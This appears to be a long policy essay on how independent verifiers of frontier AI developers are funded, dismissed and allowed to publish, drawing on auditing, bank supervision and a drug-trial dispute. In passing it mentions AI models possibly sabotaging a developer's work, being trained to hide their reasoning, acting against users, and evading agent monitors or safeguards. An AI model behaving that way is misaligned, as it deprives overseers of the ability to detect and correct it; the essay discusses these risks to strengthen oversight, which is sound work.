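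Bak-Coleman predicted that defenders would reply this way, pointing to stakes moved into charitable vehicles and to former employees who had sold their shares. He argued that individual intentions do not matter if the public cannot trust the overall structure. One of his comparisons is with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the tobacco company Philip Morris International launched in 2017 with a pledge of about $80 million a year for 12 years. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation, even though it was formally independent.

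The comparison only partly fits, because Philip Morris was the foundation's sole funder at the start, while METR has many donors and refuses AI companies' money. If a donor supplied 3% of METR's budget, a threat to stop giving would carry little weight, but at 50% it would be a serious problem. METR names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, so readers can't tell which case applies. METR could publish the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, as Epoch AI does. If it also disclosed large donors' stakes in developers, it would answer much of the criticism without costing METR any money, unless some donors insist on privacy.

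The family tie is harder to judge. It matters most if Karnofsky can still influence grants and those grants reach METR, but the published claims don't establish either condition.

### A pooled industry fund

Developers could pay into a pooled fund whose managers hire the verifiers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, could start one by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they consider similar to the audit fees of large American companies.

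The formula sets the budget, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set entry requirements for verifiers, keep a list of approved methods, and rotate verifiers so that none worked with the same company for too long. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting attempted interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

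If a fund awarded the contracts, a developer could not reward a lenient verifier with its next one. With escrow alone, the developer could still do so.

The developers would keep some influence as a group. Although they compete, they would all benefit from inexpensive, undemanding assessments, and they could use a list of approved methods to exclude the ones they find uncomfortable. Voluntary members could also leave. If one of five equal contributors left after a bad report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and it is hard to see what sanction would deter a company that was leaving anyway. Requiring members to commit to several years of contributions and pay them into escrow would reduce this risk.

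Capital spending is also a poor basis for the fee. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so much of the spending on data centres appears in other companies' accounts. A charge on all computing used to develop AI, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. The rate may also be too low. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million a year, which is less than Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity.

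A single fund would also concentrate power. If its managers thought scheming was a distraction, verifiers that studied scheming might have no other source of funding. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point about embedded evaluators when he warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

A simpler option, which needs no pooled fund, is for the developer to pay a standard fee and a neutral body to assign the verifier. Brundage has suggested a rule that companies under audit "can pay but not select", alongside the idea of pooled industry funding. As in Gujarat, the fee would have to be high enough to cover careful work.

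Developers disagree about how much control to give up over who verifies them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's June framework combines pooled funding with safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's blueprint would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom, which campaigns for government-licensed verifiers, criticises OpenAI's blueprint for allowing this.

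### A compulsory levy

A levy works like a pooled fund that no company can leave. The best-known model in auditing is the fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect audit firms. The board draws up its budget and the SEC approves it. Companies listed in the United States pay most of the bill in proportion to their market value, with an exemption for the smallest. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts if the company is behind on the fee, so almost every company that owes the fee pays it.

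This levy pays for the people who inspect the auditors, while companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. If AI regulators copied it exactly, Anthropic could keep hiring Accenture, and a public body would check the quality of Accenture's work. Those checks could catch careless or biased assessments afterwards, but the incentive to please the client would remain.

A levy can also pay for the checks themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges those banks for its work and stations its own examiners at the largest ones. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to inspectors working inside banks. But Anthropic chose to admit METR, whereas banks must accept their examiners.

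Compulsory fees can still create a conflict of interest if companies can choose whom they pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the agency in 2007 from a regulator with a stricter reputation. Washington Mutual collapsed the next year, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI levy with several competing licensed verifiers could recreate this problem unless someone other than the developer chose the verifier.

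A levy gives little protection against politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, but companies that dislike an overseer can lobby for changes like this instead of withholding their fees.

### Direct government payment

A government can pay verifiers from general taxation, by employing them or by hiring outside organisations. The legislature sets the overall budget and an agency picks the verifier. This already happens on a small scale, through the UK's AI Security Institute and through contracts such as METR's with the European AI Office. A developer cannot stop these payments, and one agency can plan work across the whole industry.

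The government becomes the client, however, and it may want its national AI companies to grow, or may use the same models in its armed forces. A verifier that depends on next year's contract has a reason not to embarrass it. The government's priorities can also change quickly. Four months after the US AI Safety Institute took on Scale AI, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more industry-friendly mission.

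Public payment doesn't guarantee access either. Unless the law requires a developer to cooperate, a government contractor still needs its permission, just as a nonprofit does. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that government oversight is necessary because verifiers that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". His argument supports public control over who may act as a verifier more than public payment. A government could license verifiers and fund them through a levy.

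### Insurers as payers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections since at least the 1860s. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association was the beginning of TÜV, now a group of inspection companies. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured.

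An AI insurer could hire a verifier before agreeing to cover a developer, and base the premium partly on the verifier's findings. The insurer would choose the verifier and decide how much to spend. The main advantage of this arrangement is that the insurer loses money if the verifier misses a fault, so it wants accurate findings more than most payers do. Koivula and Tlaie propose a milder version, in which insurers offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments, though the developer might still choose and pay the verifier.

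The weakness is that an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and that the policy pays out at most $500 million. An inspection that halved the risk would reduce expected damage by $250 million but save the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer would therefore refuse to pay $10 million for it, even though it would be well worth the money to everyone else. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are difficult to insure because they are systemic and global, and argue for stronger liability laws.

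An insurer may also want to keep the developer's business. If several insurers compete for a few very large clients, one can attract them by offering a lighter inspection. An insurer has little reason to publish what it learns, since the findings help it set prices and would be useful to its rivals.

### How the routes compare with escrow

The table assumes the usual version of each arrangement. The details of a contract or law could change any of the entries.

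| Route | Who selects the verifier? | Who can withdraw the money? | Who decides on renewal? | Is there enough money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | Developer | Developer, within the contract | Developer | Often, if the developer is willing |
| Escrow | Developer | Nobody alone, during the term | Developer | Only the deposit and any binding top-ups |
| Donated credits | Developer | Developer, often at once | Developer | For computing, but not salaries |
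| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer still grants access | Donors, when grants end | Donors for money, developer for access | Now growing, but unpredictable |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Members that leave | Fund | Depends on the formula and on membership |
| Levy that pays verifiers | Public body | Legislature | Public body | Can grow with the industry |
| Government budget | Public agency | Legislature or ministers | Public agency | Depends on annual politics |
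| Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, or a developer that switches insurers | Insurer | Too little for risks far above the policy limit |

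## Why do the terms for ending a contract matter?

A developer that can end a verifier's contract quickly may be able to stop an unwelcome report before anyone outside the company reads it. A long notice period helps only if the verifier keeps its access during that period. The most valuable protection is a right to publish that continues after the contract ends, whatever the reason for ending it. Even with these protections, a developer can honour every term and still decline to invite the verifier back.

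### Four ways to stop the work

Termination for convenience ends a contract without proof of a breach, and the developer only has to give the notice the contract requires. Termination for cause follows a serious breach, such as a leak, and often takes effect at once or after a short period in which the verifier can fix the problem. A suspension of access leaves the contract in force but locks the verifier out of some or all of the systems it needs. In a non-renewal, the contract runs to its agreed end and the developer doesn't offer another.

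The table shows the usual effects, though a contract can change any of them.

| | Money | Access | Data | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Developer pays for work up to the end date | Continues during the notice period, unless the contract lets the developer cut it sooner | Verifier returns or destroys confidential material | Ends, unless the contract says it survives |
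| Termination for cause | Developer may stop paying and claim damages | Usually ends at once | As above, often immediately | As above, and the developer may argue that the breach forfeited it |
| Suspension of access | Depends on whether payment follows dates or completed work | Stops, perhaps indefinitely | Verifier keeps what it has but can't collect more | Continues, but the report may be incomplete |
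| Non-renewal | Developer pays what it owes and nothing more | Ends on the agreed date | Verifier returns or destroys confidential material | Ends, unless the contract says it survives |

Under an ordinary commercial contract, the duty to keep a client's secrets normally continues after the contract ends, often for years, while a right to publish usually ends with the contract unless a clause extends it. A verifier that signs standard terms could therefore lose its right to publish when the contract ends and still have to keep the client's secrets.

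### The deferiprone trials

Something close to this happened to Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In the 1990s the drug company Apotex sponsored her trials of deferiprone, which removes excess iron from people with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. By 1996 her data suggested that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her interpretation, but the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients.

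In May 1996 Apotex ended both Toronto trials and warned Olivieri that it might sue her if she disclosed her concerns. Her contract for one trial allowed the company to keep the findings confidential for a year after the trial ended. She told her patients anyway, and published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998. In 2001 a committee of inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that she had been right to inform patients. It also criticised the hospital and the university for failing to support her effectively.

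Researchers continued to disagree about the drug, deferiprone. European regulators approved it in 1999 and American regulators in 2011, both for limited groups of patients. But the contract was just as bad whether or not Olivieri was right, because it let the company with the most to lose decide whether patients heard about a possible risk.

A longer notice period would have kept the trials going for a while and perhaps produced better data, but it would not have removed the threat of a lawsuit. To remove that threat, Olivieri needed a contract that clearly let her warn patients and publish, whether or not the trials continued.

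### A race between notice and publication

Suppose a verifier shares an unfavorable draft with the developer on day 0 and may publish it on day 45. The developer dislikes the draft and gives notice on day 1 to end the contract.

| Terms | Contract ends | What the verifier can publish on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice; right to publish ends with the contract | Day 31 | Nothing |
| 90 days' notice; right to publish ends with the contract | Day 91 | The full report, including replies to the developer's comments |
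| 30 days' notice; right to publish survives | Day 31 | The report, with whatever the verifier has checked by day 31 |
| 90 days' notice; developer cuts access on day 1 | Day 91 | The draft, with no further checks |

With 30 days' notice, the contract ends two weeks before the verifier may publish, so the report goes unpublished unless the right to publish outlasts the contract. With 90 days' notice, the verifier may publish more than six weeks before the contract ends.

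The last row shows that notice does little for a verifier without access. If the developer objects on day 10 that the verifier tested an outdated version of a safeguard, a verifier that still had access could repeat the test within days. Without access, it has to drop the finding or publish it next to an objection it cannot answer, and either choice weakens the report even though the developer has not terminated the contract.

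The example also assumes that the developer first learns of the bad news on day 0, which is unlikely when the verifier's staff work in the developer's offices. They request logs, interview engineers and ask follow-up questions, so the developer may see where an investigation is heading before a draft exists. If the developer gave 90 days' notice on day −60, the contract would end on day 30, again before publication. The notice period would have to exceed 105 days for the contract to outlast publication.

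A standstill clause would deal with this better than lengthening the notice period further. Once the verifier told the developer in writing that it was investigating a serious concern, the developer could not terminate for convenience until the verifier had published its findings or dropped the matter. A verifier might abuse this by declaring a concern whenever its contract seemed at risk, so the standstill should last no more than perhaps six months and apply only once to each concern.

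### What happens when a company changes its auditor

Financial regulators have long worried about companies that dismiss an auditor to avoid bad news. American rules deal with this mainly through disclosure. A listed company that changes its auditor must report the change publicly within four business days, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the SEC's form for announcing important events. It has to state:

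- whether it dismissed the auditor, or the auditor resigned or declined to stand again;
- whether the auditor gave an adverse or qualified opinion, or declined to give one, in either of the past two years;
- whether the two sides had a serious disagreement during that time, or since, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit.

The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. If the company consulted the new auditor beforehand about a disputed accounting question or the opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose that too. But a company with no serious disagreement or other reportable problem does not have to explain why it changed auditors, and few companies report a disagreement.

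British law relies more on the auditor. An auditor leaving a public interest company, a category that includes most listed companies, banks and insurers, must state its reasons. The company must send the statement to its shareholders unless it persuades a court that the auditor is seeking needless publicity for defamatory claims. The auditor also sends a copy to Companies House, the public register. Auditors have often kept these statements short and bland. Shareholders also have a stronger protection, because they can go to court if a company removes its auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatments or audit procedures.

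The evidence on opinion shopping, the search for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion, depends heavily on what researchers compare. Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, but that those that changed did not receive clean opinions more often afterwards. This seemed to suggest that opinion shopping rarely worked, but the comparison does not account for the possibility that a company in financial difficulty might have received an even worse opinion from its old auditor.

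Lennox (2000) tried to correct for this with data on British companies. He estimated how a company's finances, its previous opinion and a change of auditor affected its chance of an unfavourable opinion. He then predicted that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. This suggests that they did shop successfully for favourable opinions, sometimes by keeping a lenient auditor. Nobody can observe the opinions that companies didn't receive, so the result depends on his model being roughly right.

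A version of the American rule would suit AI well. The developer would have to announce within days that a verifier was leaving, describe any disagreement over findings, scope or access, and publish the verifier's reply. The rule on prior consultations would also make it harder for a developer to sound out several verifiers and hire the most agreeable one. The AI version should cover non-renewal, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by signing short contracts.

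Disclosure would probably still work less well in AI than in auditing. A listed company must have an auditor, so it cannot dismiss one without finding another, and the replacement will ask what went wrong. A developer working under voluntary agreements can go without a replacement, or say that a pilot has ended as planned.

### Letting a developer leave quickly

Developers have good reasons to want to be able to end a contract quickly. METR announced on 31 August 2026 that earlier in the year its access credentials had been stolen and, in a separate incident, attackers had systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. But if thieves had taken the credentials of an embedded team, the developer could not have waited 90 days to cut off access. A developer might also want to remove a tester who copied model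 weights (the files that contain a trained model) or a verifier whose work was plainly incompetent.

Most of these problems call for a quick suspension of access and not a quick end to the contract. An agreement could separate the two as follows:

1. The developer may immediately block any account or person that it reasonably believes poses a security risk. It blocks no more than it needs to.
2. Within two working days, it gives the verifier written reasons. The verifier may tell the public that a suspension has taken place.
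3. The holder of the verifier's money keeps paying on schedule.
4. Within ten working days, a neutral decision-maker with security expertise decides whether to restore access, replace a member of the team or move the work to supervised computers on the developer's premises.
5. The developer may end the contract only if the decision-maker finds a serious breach that the verifier can't or won't fix.
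6. The verifier may still publish what it had found before the suspension, under the agreed rules on confidential information.

The sixth step applies even to a verifier that has leaked secrets, because the public still needs to know if that verifier has found a model to be dangerous. The developer can sue for the harm that the leak caused.

If a verifier fabricates its results, a right to publish that survives termination would protect a false report. The decision-maker could require the verifier to hand its records to a second organisation, which would publish its own opinion alongside the report. This would delay some honest reports by a few weeks, but it seems better than letting the developer decide which results are false.

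Poor work is less urgent, so the developer could give the verifier 30 days to correct specific failures, such as promised tests it never ran, before the neutral decision-maker brought in a replacement. The list of acceptable grounds for termination should be short, and it should exclude disagreement with the findings, damage to the developer's reputation and a general loss of trust. A developer can claim a loss of trust whenever it likes, and an outsider has no way to check.

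The arrangement needs a decision-maker who has security clearance from the developer but does not depend on it for work. Few people meet both conditions today. A retired judge with a technical adviser might be suitable, if both sides chose them at the start and paid them in advance.

Verifiers also need a way to leave. An embedded team that has lost the access it needs may conclude that staying would lend credibility to a process that no longer works. It should be able to resign, keep the money it has earned and explain its reasons publicly, as a departing British auditor can.

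### How long the 2026 agreements last

The embedded evaluation agreements of 2026 are short or have no published length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The table shows what the verifiers, the developers and the press have said about these and other agreements.

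| Verifier and developer | Length or scope | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Wider access, which Apollo hopes for |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | About eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access, which both sides intend |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | A broader assessment of monitoring, if they agree on its scope |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Wider access and publication rights, which Anthropic will consider |
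| Accenture at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Work for other developers too |

Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest for five years, but the contract itself could be shorter or easier to end. When they announced the partnership, Anthropic said that details of how embedded evaluation would work were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Because the deal is non-exclusive and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, Anthropic could shift work to another evaluator without ending the contract.

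METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the widest access of any of these verifiers. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but gives no end date or notice period for the arrangement. Coverage of the other agreements also omits notice periods, the grounds for termination, and what would happen to data and unfinished reports if one side left early. Developers and verifiers could publish these clauses without revealing technical secrets. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether METR would still be free to publish after its contract ends.

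Notice periods hardly matter for the shortest pilots. Transluce's entire engagement lasts six weeks, less than half of a 90-day notice period. The important terms are those that determine whether Transluce can publish after the engagement ends and whether OpenAI can restrict its access during it.

Developers can limit access without ending an agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. These grounds resemble the short list that a termination clause needs. However, "intellectual property" could cover a great deal at an AI company, and Apollo may struggle to prove that OpenAI had another motive.

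In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo Research's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could make this public because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They don't restore access, but they make it harder for OpenAI to restrict it quietly.

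### The next invitation

Almost every verifier in the table has something to gain from staying on good terms with the developer. A possible second assessment would give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi. A researcher who cares about safety could badly want this. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a natural way to build a new programme, but it means that the evaluators start with little access and depend on OpenAI for more.

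Apollo's pilot could create the same pressure before it ends. Apollo plans one report on the incentives that training gives a model, and a second on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect hidden reasoning. If Apollo publishes the first report while it still needs access for the second, harsh findings could make the rest of the work harder. Apollo could avoid this by publishing both reports at the end, but the public would then wait longer for the first one.

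Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University described to CNBC the worry of an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, a verifier known for criticising OpenAI might also lose work from Google.

METR's list of publications includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's systems and risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, or about one every two months. At that rate, METR is probably discussing its next project with Anthropic while still finishing the current one.

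The same list suggests that verifiers don't always lose access when they criticize a company. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Anthropic went on working with METR and gave it employee-like access in October. This is encouraging, but a vulnerability that a company can fix is easier to accept than most bad news. A finding that a company should delay its most profitable model would be a harder test. The list also can't show whether METR ever softened a conclusion to protect the relationship.

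A developer could weaken this incentive by promising a verifier access to its next two or three major models, whatever the verifier concludes about the first. The promise would need to include a fixed budget and a minimum period of access for each model. Otherwise, the developer could technically keep the promise by granting access for a single day.

Another option is a single long term with no possibility of renewal. In the United States, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, serves one term of 15 years. Applying this rule to verifiers would remove their incentive to seek reappointment. But if only four organisations could do a job and each served for two years, the developer would run out of verifiers after eight years. Allowing a verifier to return after a gap of two or three years would solve that, but it would also bring back a weaker version of the incentive.

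Neither approach stops other developers from avoiding a critical verifier, so Bak-Coleman's objection about future access still stands.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also discourage scrutiny by punishing employees who talk to a verifier. Three former OpenAI researchers say the company punished them for doing so, which OpenAI denies.

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that he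 believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni gave a similar account, saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

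OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it does not dismiss people for raising them. It did not publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

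Both accounts concern how the researchers handled information, but they differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. The public evidence doesn't settle either point. OpenAI may have evidence about its former employees that it can't properly publish, but a company with a weak case would also have reason to stay silent.

Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. But the agreed work is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour that METR had proposed, and thezvi reports that all three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

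Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is his account of what they told him, and nobody has independently measured how widespread the fear is.

The November rules may add to this caution. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But an employee with a serious worry might not want the company to know that they had approached an assessor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find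 their blind spots.

To protect these employees, a contract between the developer and the verifier could state which information staff may share with the verifier and promise that sharing it will never count as misconduct. It could also require the developer to give written reasons to any employee it dismisses over contact with the verifier, and let a neutral person examine the evidence in private. That person could confirm that a breach had occurred without publishing anything about the employee or the company's secrets. With such a review, OpenAI could have answered the researchers' main accusation without breaking its rule against discussing individual cases in public.

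## What may a developer check or remove before a report is published?

A developer has good reasons to read a report before release, point out errors and remove a few sensitive details, but not to decide whether the report is published. Some 2026 agreements still let it do so. Under their agreements with Anthropic, METR can publish without the company's approval, but SecureBio cannot. It also matters a great deal whether the verifier may tell readers that material was removed and say whether its conclusions depended on that material.

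### From advance sight to approval

A contract can give the developer several different powers over a draft. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the developer may do | What the public can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | Read the draft before release | Little directly, though the developer can lobby the verifier to soften it |
| Correction of facts | Point out errors, which the verifier may or may not accept | Judgements that the developer has presented as factual errors |
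| Redaction in fixed categories | Remove, for example, passwords and customers' data | Evidence that falls within a broadly worded category |
| Open-ended redaction | Remove anything that is not already public | Most of the support for a conclusion |
| Delay | Postpone publication | The chance to act on the findings in time |
| Approval | Refuse publication | The whole report, and perhaps the knowledge that it exists |

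A two-week delay usually does less harm than removing every number from a report, but a developer that can delay a report indefinitely can in practice veto it. A contract could prevent this by setting a deadline. For example, it could give the developer ten working days to request redactions and let the verifier publish if the developer doesn't respond by then.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how developers can see a report before publication without having to approve it. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish. It told them the draft was a notice, not a request for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

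Approval rights do the most damage across many reports, because the published reports can mislead as a group even if each one is honest. In a hypothetical case, verifiers complete ten assessments, four are unfavourable, and developers block three of those four. The public sees seven reports, one of them unfavourable, so 14% of assessments appear unfavourable when the true figure is 40%.

Developers can sometimes achieve the same result without an approval right. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. Four companies stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

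A verifier can also censor itself. METR stands by the conclusions of its pilot but wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but an equally weak claim that flattered a company might have stayed in. Limits on redaction can't prevent such omissions, because the developer doesn't request them.

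### Why developers need some control

A verifier with deep access may see customers' conversations, employees' personal information and unfixed security holes. Publishing these could harm people who had no part in the evaluation. It could also help attackers, particularly if a report explained how to get past a company's safeguards.

Biological risks raise the same problem more seriously, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes several levels of disclosure, with some information shared only within trusted networks of experts and some kept private. Evaluators would share information more widely only when they were highly confident that doing so would not create new dangers. The Forum represents developers, who also benefit from discretion for other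 reasons, but verifiers have similar concerns. Apollo Research, for example, limits what it publishes because its research could sometimes be dangerous if misused.

In most of these cases, the developer needs to remove a detail but not the finding. A verifier can report that a model gave dangerous help with a biological task without printing the model's answer. It can also report that it got past a safeguard in two hours and leave out the method.

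Trade secrets are harder to handle because a secret can itself be evidence of risk. Suppose a developer invents a training method that makes its models much more capable but also rewards them for hiding their reasoning. The method would be valuable to competitors and also the main reason to worry about the models. A person familiar with the negotiations between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap was a key sticking point and led to disputes and redactions.

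In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work, reading both the public and unredacted versions. METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had marked four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had marked the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR thought it also concerned operational security.

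These redactions were in Anthropic's own report, not METR's, but a second organisation could check a verifier's report in the same way. It could read the redacted and unredacted versions and tell the public whether the labels were accurate and whether the missing passages mattered.

### The terms before the pledges

OpenAI used to have an explicit right to approve outside testers' reports. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) included excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which let a tester publish research only if the publication was non-commercial, disclosed none of OpenAI's confidential information and had OpenAI's written approval.

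The definition of confidential information covered the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date, and anything the tester had created or discovered by using that model. A tester's own findings about an unreleased model were therefore OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI decided not to release the model, perhaps because of those findings, the tester would still need its permission to publish them.

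Another clause made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers that OpenAI had the power to approve the report. OpenAI later disclosed that power, which was an improvement, but a reader of an individual report might never have seen the disclosure. A separate, less restrictive excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempted academic work on publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology.

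OpenAI said that it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It named three that testers had published after such a review: METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on the o1 model, and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular. These show that OpenAI let testers publish substantial work, but not whether it refused other reports or whether testers softened a draft to get it approved. A veto also makes checking for accuracy a much stronger power, because the developer then decides any disagreement about what is accurate.

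Other developers had similar arrangements. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that companies had previously required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, it asked the company to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust its judgement of them.

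### The October negotiations

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing that reports would leak trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies' replies did not rule this out. Anthropic objected that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but it may have accurately described some of them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports, but it could still have wanted control over particular passages. The published terms are better evidence than either reply, and they suggest that the account was partly right.

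One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for how developers should treat evaluators. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, each with its own publication rights. The table follows Reuters' description.

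| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact; the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This right should make Anthropic more careful, since a developer that removed an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret would risk the verifier saying publicly that it wasn't one.

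It is less clear what Anthropic may redact. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says that Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The difference matters because a verifier can tell readers whether an unpublished fact affected its conclusions only if it has seen the fact.

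SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish the review. It did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, so Anthropic does not seem to use its approval right to keep everything private.

Because biological information can be dangerous, Anthropic has good reason to check SecureBio's drafts especially carefully. That danger is a much weaker reason for Anthropic to have a right to approve them, since it could remove hazardous details without being able to block SecureBio's conclusion. If Anthropic thinks a new partner needs a trial period, it could limit what the partner sees at first, and would not need to control what the partner says about that material.

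### A large redaction in practice

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the clearest example so far of redaction affecting important evidence. The report explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what it had removed.

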